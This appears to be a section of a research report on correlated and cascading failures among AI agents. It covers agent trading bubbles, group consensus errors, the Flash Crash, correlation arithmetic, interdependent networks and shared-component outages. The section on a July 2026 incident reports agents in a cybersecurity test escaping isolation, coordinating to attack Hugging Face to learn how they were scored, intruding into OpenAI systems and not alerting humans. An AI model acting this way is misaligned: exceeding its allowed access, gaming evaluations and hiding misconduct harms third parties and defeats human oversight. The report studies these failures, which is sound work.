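*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models in a reinforcing market where the price could rise far above its basic value of 60. The study counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

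| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average rounds for the price to halve after its peak |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 3.2 |
| o3 | 100% | 2.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.3 |
| The other ten models | 0% | No bubbles |

Most of the models were steadier than people, and three stayed at or very close to 60. But four of the five models that formed bubbles took at least twice as long as people to come back down. The human figure is rough because it comes from only six markets.

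Results for single models did not predict what happened when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs of the mixed market, sometimes after a long quiet period.

To see why, they placed one advanced model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had each forecast prices close to 60 when grouped with copies of itself, but here both followed the trend because that earned more. GPT-5 Mini still reduced the price swings, while Gemini-3-Flash anticipated the other models' forecasts, earned more and made the swings larger.

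An assessor who tested each model separately would have missed this. A safety test for trading agents needs the same mixture of models that will trade, and enough repeated runs to show how much the outcome varies. The market's rules matter too. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) found, for instance, that enough money firmly committed early could stabilize groups of agents in bank-run and lending games.

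### Whether groups of agents catch shared errors

A group can correct a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this with a well-known logic puzzle. People see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and decide which cards they must turn over to check the rule. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle and rebuilt each with agents, giving every agent one person's initial answer.

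Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The matching agents reached full agreement 85% of the time in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode with more reasoning.

Across all 100 groups, 84% of the reasoning groups agreed on the correct cards in the original puzzle and 12% agreed on wrong ones. But the puzzle is famous, so it was probably in the model's training data. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same, only 25% of the reasoning groups agreed on the right answer, and 74% agreed on a wrong one. No human groups tried the reworded version, so it is unclear how much better people would have done.

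Even when the reasoning agents could not see one another's messages, 91% of groups gave identical answers to the original puzzle, so discussion was not the main reason they agreed. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%. Some groups therefore agree because of discussion, and others because their members are copies of the same model.

A copy of an agent is a poor check on that agent's work. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models understand their teammates and found that difficult cases alone made joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. Using different models did not remove this overlap, but it did remove a further overlap specific to each model, which was larger in more accurate models. Better agents may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of the remaining ones in common.

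Agents with better information do not reliably correct the others either. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that started a debate with false information and a wrong answer ended with the right answer in only 10–36% of cases. For Llama-3.3, the rate rose from 15% with two peers that had not received the false information to 36% with four. A majority of such peers made little difference for the other two models. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that another agent's message can also pull an agent towards a particular wrong answer, even when the agent has enough evidence to reject it.

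Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 kinds of problems in teams of agents. Majorities and apparent authority figures overrode experts. When instructions were unclear or conditions changed, agents with fixed roles tended to keep doing their own task instead of asking what to do. The managers at Fukushima Daini, by contrast, changed their plan halfway through. Huang and colleagues say these failures resemble familiar ones in human groups, so a simulation without people can't show whether agents or humans do worse.

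People have weaknesses that agents may lack. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone could see a thermometer that was always right, but the instructions warned that it might be wrong. Participants also saw one another's earlier estimates, to which the researchers sometimes added small errors.

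When an error entered the shared record and several people saw the same wrong number, groups stayed close to a wrong value longer than when each person saw a different error. GPT agents in the same experiment became less confident but showed less of this weakness.

The source of the error therefore seems to matter more than whether the group consists of people or agents. Agents may cope well with a faulty number in a shared record when they can easily see a good instrument, but they are much less reliable when the mistake is one their model tends to make. A bound that relies on agents checking one another should be based on tests with mistakes of this kind.

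### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that got around their isolation in July 2026 were among tens of thousands taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored.

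These agents were good at correcting some mistakes. When one proposed an explanation for a technical fault, others reported cases that didn't fit, and the group dropped the idea. But they never corrected the belief behind most of their work, which was that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained an answer in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out on the first night. As in the reinforcing market, they had little feedback to show that they were wrong.

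Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided the most damaging actions but carried on with the rest. A third, which had made one of the discoveries that led to the attack, vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Another agent noted that the attack went beyond what the task allowed, then reasoned: "peers doing it. We should continue."

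A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent took an urgent security concern to the other agents instead.

If each of 700 people had a 1% chance of reporting an attack, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than 1 in 1,000. This calculation doesn't apply to 700 agents that share a model, because their decisions aren't independent. A bound therefore shouldn't rely on a larger agent population being more likely to contain a whistleblower, although human organisations have also kept secrets for years.

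OpenAI's staff had already tried to fix the problem once. Heavy traffic from earlier agents caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI replaced the server those agents had been using to communicate. It restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, new agents were exchanging messages again.

The attack was stopped from outside the group. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Some of those agents mistook the lockout for maintenance or an overloaded service and waited for access to return. Agents continued to intrude into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

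The investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying events from July 7 to 13. They did not examine how well the safeguards worked, so their findings can't show whether people could have stopped the attack sooner. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but the researchers said it made no important cuts beyond those they marked.

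METR and Redwood also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to search some 1,300 long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so the numbers of agents that refused or thought about reporting are uncertain.

The incident is also an imperfect example of an emergent failure, because the agents knew they were attacking someone, even though nobody running the test intended the attack. It also doesn't show how often agents in general would join an attack, because the sample contains only agents that found the channel, many of them had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained some agents to cooperate in certain situations.

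### Relying on people outside the system

People outside an agent population can still notice trouble and respond, as Hugging Face did. They don't need to understand every step the agents take. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught the problem in 8–18% of all corrections, but fixed only one directly. The agents found most faults in code and logs, while the person was useful for spotting results that made no physical sense. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements were five times further apart than the minimum in the settings, and an agent corrected the program.

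A modest rate of correction can contain a cascade. Suppose R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, would be 1.2 if nobody intervened. If people stop 30% of those failures before they happen, R falls to 0.84 and the average cascade involves about six failures. If they stop only 15%, R stays above 1, at 1.02.

The rate may well fall as people come to rely on agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, for which they have had less practice.

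In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this from four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI aid, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

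Manual fallbacks also need staff, equipment and up-to-date records. Suppose a food distributor's agents process 10,000 orders a day, including 1,500 urgent orders for hospitals and care homes. If the remaining staff can process 2,000 orders a day by hand, they can cover all the urgent ones when the agents fail. If staff cuts reduce that to 500 a day, a five-day failure leaves 5,000 urgent orders unfilled. The total backlog rises only from 40,000 to 47,500 orders, so a measure of lost sales would barely reflect the change.

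Practice can keep skills from declining. Airlines make pilots train in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face in the air. A company that uses agents could switch them off for a day and record how much essential work people complete. The drill should come without warning, since failures of fast agents may leave people little time to prepare. It should involve the staff who would be on duty in a real failure, rather than a few veterans who remember how the work was done before agents.

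If there has been no recent drill of this kind, an assessor should not count on people to take over, however well they coped in past crises. The assessor should also plant a problem that the agents ought to report, then check whether any of them tells a human.

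## Adjusting for faster and more similar agents

AI agents could spread a failure faster than people did in past crises, so more harm could occur before anyone intervenes. Agents that run on the same model could also fail at the same moment, which makes a large initial loss more likely. A bound based on historical crises therefore needs separate corrections for speed and similarity.

### Growth before anyone responds

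If a failure doubles every d hours and people need T hours to stop it, it grows by this factor before they do:

growth = 2^(T/d)

Suppose a company takes 12 hours to find a fault in its agents and shut them down. In that time, ten corrupted accounts become about 14 if the number doubles every day, or 40,960 if it doubles every hour.

Growth depends only on the ratio of T to d. If failures doubled 24 times as fast but the company also responded 24 times as fast, in half an hour, the growth factor would again be 1.4. Automated monitoring might respond that quickly to some faults, but a response that waits for a manager to wake up and approve a shutdown probably would not be fast enough.

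The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Shortening it from an hour to 45 minutes raises the growth factor over 12 hours from 4,096 to about 65,000. An assessor should therefore report a range and cap it at whatever the failure can reach. If the agents manage 5,000 accounts, for example, the cap is 5,000 even if the growth calculation gives 40,960.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, is probably the best-documented failure that unfolded faster than people could respond. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' joint account. Schapiro (2010), who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, gave the US Senate further figures in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*.

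| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index |
| 2:42 | The Dow Jones index is down 3.9% from the previous day |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.16% |
| About 90 seconds later | The Dow has regained 543 points, most of what it lost after 2:42 |
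| 3:08 | Futures prices are nearly back to where they were before the drop |
| Close | The Dow ends the day down 3.20% |

The program sold at a pace equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Its target would be 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000, and 4,500 after a minute in which they exchanged 50,000, so heavier trading during a panic made it sell faster.

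Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. But these firms and other short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Just before the pause, buy orders were at less than 1% of their level that morning.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong, but it helped because traders and their programs could place new orders, which the exchange matched in an auction when it reopened. Even a fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger the circuit breaker for the whole stock market.

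Speed then helped the recovery, though less for individual shares than for the index. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and one share that had opened above $40 traded for a penny. The exchanges cancelled such trades in 326 securities, but trades under the 60% cutoff stood, so someone who had sold at half price kept the loss.

A failure among AI agents would reverse this quickly only if similar conditions held. In 2010 buyers had cash and could judge fairly well what the shares were worth from prices a few minutes earlier. An automatic pause gave them a chance to return. Most importantly, the harm was reversible, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades. An AI agent's error could not be undone this way if, for example, a patient had already taken the wrong dose of medicine.

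Much smaller and faster events are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues found 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a share price moved more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, 2012). They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Events lasting over a second followed a power law, but the pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter ones. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

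Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so there are fewer distinct strategies than traders, and many traders act alike without coordinating. In their model, price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, but only roughly with the square root of that number when there are more strategies than traders. A hundredfold increase in traders therefore makes swings about 100 times larger in the first case and about ten times larger in the second.

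*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) offers a different explanation. Such events mostly happen just after the main trading session opens or closes, when there are few orders. If traders cancel some of those orders, a single large trade can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program places it. The paper counts 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 for 100 heavily traded shares, but 444 of the 2021 events involved one airline's shares on one day.

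They also found that prices did not always recover quickly. Just after most events, the price stayed at its extreme, though a few prices bounced back after a single trade. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a price would recover almost fully. If they are right about the cause, slowing down machines would not prevent these events, and an assessor should instead check whether enough buyers remain at quiet times.

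### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Suppose that each of n agents has the same probability p of failing on a given day. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then:

variance of the share that fails = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the share typically strays from its average. With p at 1%, it is as follows, in percentage points:

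| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 4.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.45 |

The average failure rate is 1% a day with or without correlation. With 1,000 independent agents, about ten fail each day, and the number rarely differs much from that. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 14 times larger, so many days have few failures and a few days have very many.

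Adding agents helps only with mistakes specific to one agent, such as a typing error in its instructions, because these average out across a large population. If the underlying model misreads a certain kind of document, every agent that processes such a document can make the same mistake. As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero, leaving only r. With r = 0.2, the average across a million agents varies about as much as the average across five independent ones.

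The Gradient Institute's name for this problem, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, is monoculture collapse.

The standard deviation is still a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose that 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, and that they behave identically on 20% of days and fail independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.2, and all 1,000 fail together about one day in 500. But if the failure rate instead varies smoothly from day to day, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, the chance that at least 90% fail on a given day is less than 1 in 500,000. Bounding the worst case from a correlation alone therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

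### How alike real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, across more than 350 models, how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

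Random guessing is a low standard, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Matching wrong answers are also not the r in the formula, which depends on how often two agents fail on the same occasion. If joint failures are k times as common as they would be among independent agents, then:

r = (k − 1) × p/(1 − p)

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* put k between 3.8 and 11.2 for difficult cases in its test. If k were the same for agents that fail 1% of the time, r would be about 0.03 to 0.10. For 1,000 agents, the standard deviation of the share that fail would be 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if they failed independently. These figures are illustrative, because k may be quite different for another task.

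Evidence on actions is scarcer than evidence on quiz answers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios that varied the price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. It removed the part of each model's trading that responded to that gap, since traders who correct a wrong price ought to agree. The remaining trading was still correlated across models, and more so for more capable ones. Seven models make only 21 pairs, but the result is consistent with the much larger study of quiz answers.

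Different models can also fail together because of the situation they are in. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* found collective failures across model families in bank runs, crowdfunding and debt rollovers (where lenders decide whether to renew a loan).

### Two studies of agents in finance

Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, use mathematics to analyze a fleet of agents that share one model. They prove that adding agents cannot reduce the fleet's expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below a certain floor. The floor is higher when agents defer to one another. If they defer more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a shared fault.

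The paper concludes that monitoring cannot remove this floor and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. For irreversible harm, the conclusion depends on the assumption that no review can catch the harmful action before it happens. That assumption would not hold for a bank that delays every large payment for an hour. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so its proof gives a reason to expect a floor but does not show how high it is.

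Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated agents that manage people's savings and reached a different conclusion about model providers. Each agent assesses 20 shares, adjusts the client's holdings, applies automatic risk rules and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when markets become volatile, and 30% halve them after a client loses 15%.

The simulation uses stock returns from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022, and provider market shares from chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. At that level of concentration, the agents' views vary like those of about two independent investors, and no amount of variety among providers would raise that number above 3.5.

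Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was at least 0.6% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. For the 5% case, several changes had these effects on it:

| Change | Effect on the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's shares | No measurable change |
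| Each trade takes five days instead of one | 24% smaller |
| Agents' risk rules have different settings | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied rules and a limit on the agents' daily trading | 63% smaller |

Concentration among providers did not matter here because the agents' views mostly concern which shares to hold. An agent that sells one share buys another, so its trades can disturb both prices without moving the whole market. The whole market falls only when many agents reduce their total holdings at once, and the risk rules make them do that whichever model they use.

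Speed mattered more. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

Concentration did increase the harm when the fault began with one provider. Kohli fed a false, pessimistic signal to the agents of one provider for five days. The market fell by about 1.1% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.7% when it served 40%, and 0.2% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of their shares.

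The two studies therefore conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Limiting dependence on one model protects against a fault in that model, and varying the risk rules protects against a market shock that every agent reacts to.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the simulation has no traders who bet against them. The finding about concentration may also not hold if real models make the same forecast for the whole market. A shared forecast that all shares will fall would act more like the false signal than like ordinary disagreement over which shares to buy.

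### Reasons for a smaller correction

Agents on the same model can have different instructions, tools and owners, which should reduce r. In 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, reported on simulated agents deciding whether to withdraw money. Simple programs that learn by trial and error all rushed to withdraw, but language models reached different beliefs and were harder to predict. But variety has to be large to help much. Halving r from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the standard deviation for 1,000 agents only from 4.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

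To reduce harm, the variety among agents also has to affect the behaviour that causes it. When Kohli tailored the agents' views more closely to each client, the market-wide fall grew by 3–6%, because the agents still used the same kinds of risk rules.

A shared model also has an advantage, because its developer can repair a fault everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 agents have separate faults, ten are out of action at any time, and each takes five days to repair. Those ten failures add up to 50 lost agent-days of work. If a shared fault stops all 1,000 agents but the developer fixes it in an hour, about 42 agent-days are lost, so by this measure the shared fault is slightly less harmful.

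Total lost time is the wrong measure when people need some agents to keep working. A hospital might be able to replace ten failed agents with staff, but not 1,000, even for an hour. The developer also has to notice a fault before patching it, and the patch does not reverse payments or orders the agents have already made. A bad update can spread through the same channel as a good one, and Nagaraj's analysis treats such an update as a shock to the whole fleet.

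The strongest reason for a smaller correction is that people also acted alike in past crises. Before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion with formulas that sold shares as prices fell, and a handful of institutions made a large share of those sales. In August 2007, investment funds with similar holdings sold at about the same time. Past losses already include the effects of this similarity, so an assessor should correct only for the increase in similarity. If r was 0.1 in the past and is 0.2 for agents, the standard deviation rises by a factor of about 1.4, not 14.

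It isn't obvious that r has increased in markets where people once followed a single formula. One sign that it might have is a finding, cited by Kohli, that language models extrapolate recent share returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters do.

### Correcting the bound

To adjust for speed, an assessor can compare how much the past crisis grew before the response with how much an agent failure would grow before the response. Suppose a past failure doubled every day until people stopped it after three days, and a failure among agents would double every six hours.

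| | Past crisis | Agents, faster response | Agents, same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 24 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Response time | 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Growth before response | 8 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| Multiply past loss by | 1 | 2 | 512 |

The correction is 2 or 512, depending on a response time that the company could measure in a drill. If the company has never held a drill, the assessor should use the slower response time.

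This method suits failures that keep doubling until someone stops them. For market crashes, a simulation may be better. Kohli replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, became 8.6 percentage points deeper than without agents. The low point in 2008 was 1.5 percentage points higher, because the agents sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom. A single multiplier would therefore be wrong for at least one of these crises.

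Similarity requires a different correction, because it doesn't change the average number of failures. A limit on expected loss needs correcting only if harm isn't proportional to that number, as when people can cover a small failure but not a large one. Suppose staff can do the work of 50 agents out of 1,000. If agents fail independently at a rate of 1%, more than 50 would almost never fail together. In the earlier example, where agents sometimes behave as exact copies, all 1,000 fail about one day in 500, and staff can cover only 5% of the work.

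A bound on the worst case, or on the probability of a large loss, nearly always needs a correction for similarity. This correction compounds with the one for speed. A shared fault that begins with 200 failures instead of ten is about 4.3 doublings ahead. If failures double every hour, that does as much damage as responding 4.3 hours later. But if the assessor estimated the bound from recent failures among the same agents, the data already reflect their speed and similarity, and correcting again would count both twice.

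### When the data are too thin

Measuring correlation requires observing agents on many separate days, however many agents there are. In the example where all agents fail on the same day about once in 500 days, an assessor who watched for 200 days would have a 67% chance of never seeing this happen, and the recorded failures would then look independent.

A new version of the model makes the record even less reliable, because it can remove old shared faults and introduce new ones. Correlations measured on quizzes or in calm markets are also weak evidence, since agents may behave more alike in a crisis. Where these are the only data, an assessor should not assign a number to r.

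A stress test is less misleading in that case. The assessor can assume that every agent on the largest provider's model fails at once and stays down for the longest plausible response time, then add up the harm. Under the market shares in Kohli's study, about 80% of agents for consumer chatbots would fail, and about 40% for the services that companies build on. If the total exceeds the harm from the worst past crisis, that crisis cannot serve as the bound for these agents. A lower total is less conclusive, because rival providers' models may share the same fault.

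## Adjusting for links between sectors

Records from a single sector show how far failures spread within it, so they can give too low a bound when sectors depend on one another. Suppose each failure in a payment network causes 0.8 further payment failures on average, and a delivery network behaves the same way. In either network alone, a cascade averages five failures. If each failure also causes 0.15 failures in the other network, the average rises to 20. At 0.2 the average has no limit, even though the rate within each network is still 0.8.

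Some estimates of past losses already include harm that spread between sectors. The Great Depression spread from banks to factories and farms, for example, and figures for lost output cover all of them. An assessor who starts from economy-wide losses should therefore correct only for links that are new or have grown stronger since the crisis. A bound based only on bank failures or blackouts needs a larger correction.

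### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known model of this problem. The model has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them, with random links inside each network. Every node (a station or a computer) has one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

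The cascade runs as follows:

1. A random share of the power stations fails, and so do their partner computers.
2. Some of the remaining stations lose their connection to the main grid. They fail and take their partners with them.
3. The computers have different links from the stations, so these losses disconnect a different set of computers. Those computers fail, and so do their partner stations.
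4. Failures pass back and forth until a round disconnects nobody.

With an average of four links per node, the model's equations give these results:

| Share of nodes still working | 35% fail at the start | 40% fail at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cascade | 65% | 60% |
| After round 1 | 59% | 53% |
| After round 2 | 51% | 43% |
| After round 4 | 47% | 36% |
| After round 8 | 46% | 30% |
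| After round 12 | 46% | 22% |
| After round 15 | 46% | 0% |

The second cascade slows to between one and two percentage points a round, then speeds up and destroys everything. Someone watching at round 8 could easily think it was about to stop.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links and S the share still working at the end. Then:

One network: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

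Linked pair: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a surviving node is connected to the working part of its network. In the linked pair, a node and its partner must both be connected, so the chance is squared. When S is small, the expression is roughly kS. A single network can then keep a small working part as long as pk is above 1, so as p falls, the working part shrinks gradually and disappears when p reaches 1/k. In the pair, squaring kS makes it much smaller, so a small working part cannot survive, and the pair collapses suddenly when p falls below about 2.46/k.

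With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes are gone. The linked pair collapses when the initial damage reaches about 39% of nodes. Just before that point, 31% of its nodes still work, compared with 54% in a single network with the same initial damage.

Well-connected nodes also offer less protection when two networks are linked. In a single network, a few hubs with many links help hold the rest together when failures are random. In a linked pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links. A large bank that relies on a small software supplier has a similar weakness.

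### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Few real systems depend on each other completely. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work without a partner and found that the sudden collapse becomes gradual when dependence is weak enough. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) report that two random networks with four links per node collapse suddenly only if more than half the nodes need a partner.

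Bashan and colleagues also studied networks laid out like a street grid, where each node links only to its neighbours. Any amount of dependence between two such networks makes their collapse sudden. A single grid breaks up after losing about 41% of its nodes, while a fully dependent pair collapses at about 17%. But in their model a node can depend on one anywhere in the other network, whereas a real telephone exchange usually draws power from somewhere nearby.

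Assuming that every disconnected group fails is also pessimistic. When the European power grid split into three in 2006, most customers in each part kept their electricity.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout of September 28, 2003, which cut power to mainland Italy and Sicily. In their account, power station shutdowns disabled parts of the internet, which then caused more power stations to fail.

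The official report by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, describes a different sequence (*Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout*, 2004). A Swiss power line failed at 3:01 a.m. after electricity jumped from it to a tree. A second line then took on a load it could safely carry for only about 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre asked Rome by phone to cut imports, but the cut was too small. The second line failed at 3:25, and the remaining connections to Italy shut down within about 12 seconds.

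Italy had been importing over 6,000 megawatts. Automatic equipment disconnected some customers to balance supply and demand, but power plants also shut down, and the whole system collapsed two and a half minutes after Italy's separation. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, also attributes the collapse to a sudden loss of imports and too little automatic disconnection of customers.

Communications began to fail about three hours after the collapse. The national control centre lost its data from the Florence area and northern Rome at 6:31 a.m., and from Naples and Palermo at 8:50. UCTE concluded that the first loss had little effect on how long the restoration took, but that the second made the restoration harder to coordinate. Half the load was back after six and a half hours, and the last customers had power after 18 hours.

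*Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which Buldyrev and colleagues cite for the blackout, also places the harm from failed communications in the restoration phase. Its simulation covers only the effect of power failures on the internet, not the reverse. The Italian case is therefore good evidence that two systems can delay each other's recovery, but weak evidence for a collapse that passes back and forth between them.

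### When links help

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) tests a more realistic model of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes. When a line fails in this model, its electricity moves to other lines, which may overload. The communication network lets a control centre see the overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines fail.

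Korkali and colleagues removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the number of links between power and communications. In two designs, more links made the grid more robust. One gave the communication equipment reliable backup power, and the other let it fail where customers had lost electricity. More links did harm only in a third design, in which each communication failure immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place. They consider that design unrealistic for power grids.

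The same distinction matters for AI agents. A grid keeps running with less information if an agent that only advises its operators fails, but all payments stop if an agent that has to approve each one fails. An assessor should check which kind of link each agent creates before deciding whether that agent raises or lowers the bound.

Links can also help by spreading load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) simulated this by dropping grains of sand onto the nodes of two networks. A node with too many grains passes one to each neighbour, which may then overflow too.

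Each network had 2,000 nodes, with three internal links per node. With almost no links between the networks, large cascades were fairly common. When about 7.5% of nodes had a link to the other network, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of a given network was about 70% lower, because the other network usually absorbed the extra load. With more links than that, the chance rose again because more cascades arrived from the other network and the added links let the system hold more sand, which fed larger cascades.

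This optimum is the level of linking that best protects one network from its own largest cascades. As links increased, the largest cascades across both networks grew modestly, mainly because the system held more load. The best level can also differ between the networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with links to the other at about 5% of its nodes, and the larger-capacity network did best at about 30%.

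A bound based on each sector's record could be too low, because links between sectors could improve every record while making the worst case for all of them worse. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) uses the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

### Failures of shared components

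Many sectors can also fail together because they use the same product, even if none depends directly on another. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing centres in northern Virginia disrupted banking, payment, messaging and government services.

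| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 8.5 million computers | More than 17 million user reports on the outage tracker Downdetector |
| Time to correct the original fault | 78 minutes | Under 3 hours |
| Time to recover | 97% of affected systems after six days | About 15 hours |

CrowdStrike withdrew its update quickly, but someone often had to restart the computers that had already crashed and delete a file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

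The harm was limited partly because the update hit less than 1% of Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Apple and Linux machines kept working, and computers that were switched off while the update was available never received it. The crashes also did not spread between computers or destroy stored data, so technicians knew what to repair and had working machines to use.

The Amazon outage looks more like an emergent failure. Two automated programs were updating the address record for a database service. One ran slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the record empty and the database unreachable. Each program was doing its job, and the failure came from how they interacted.

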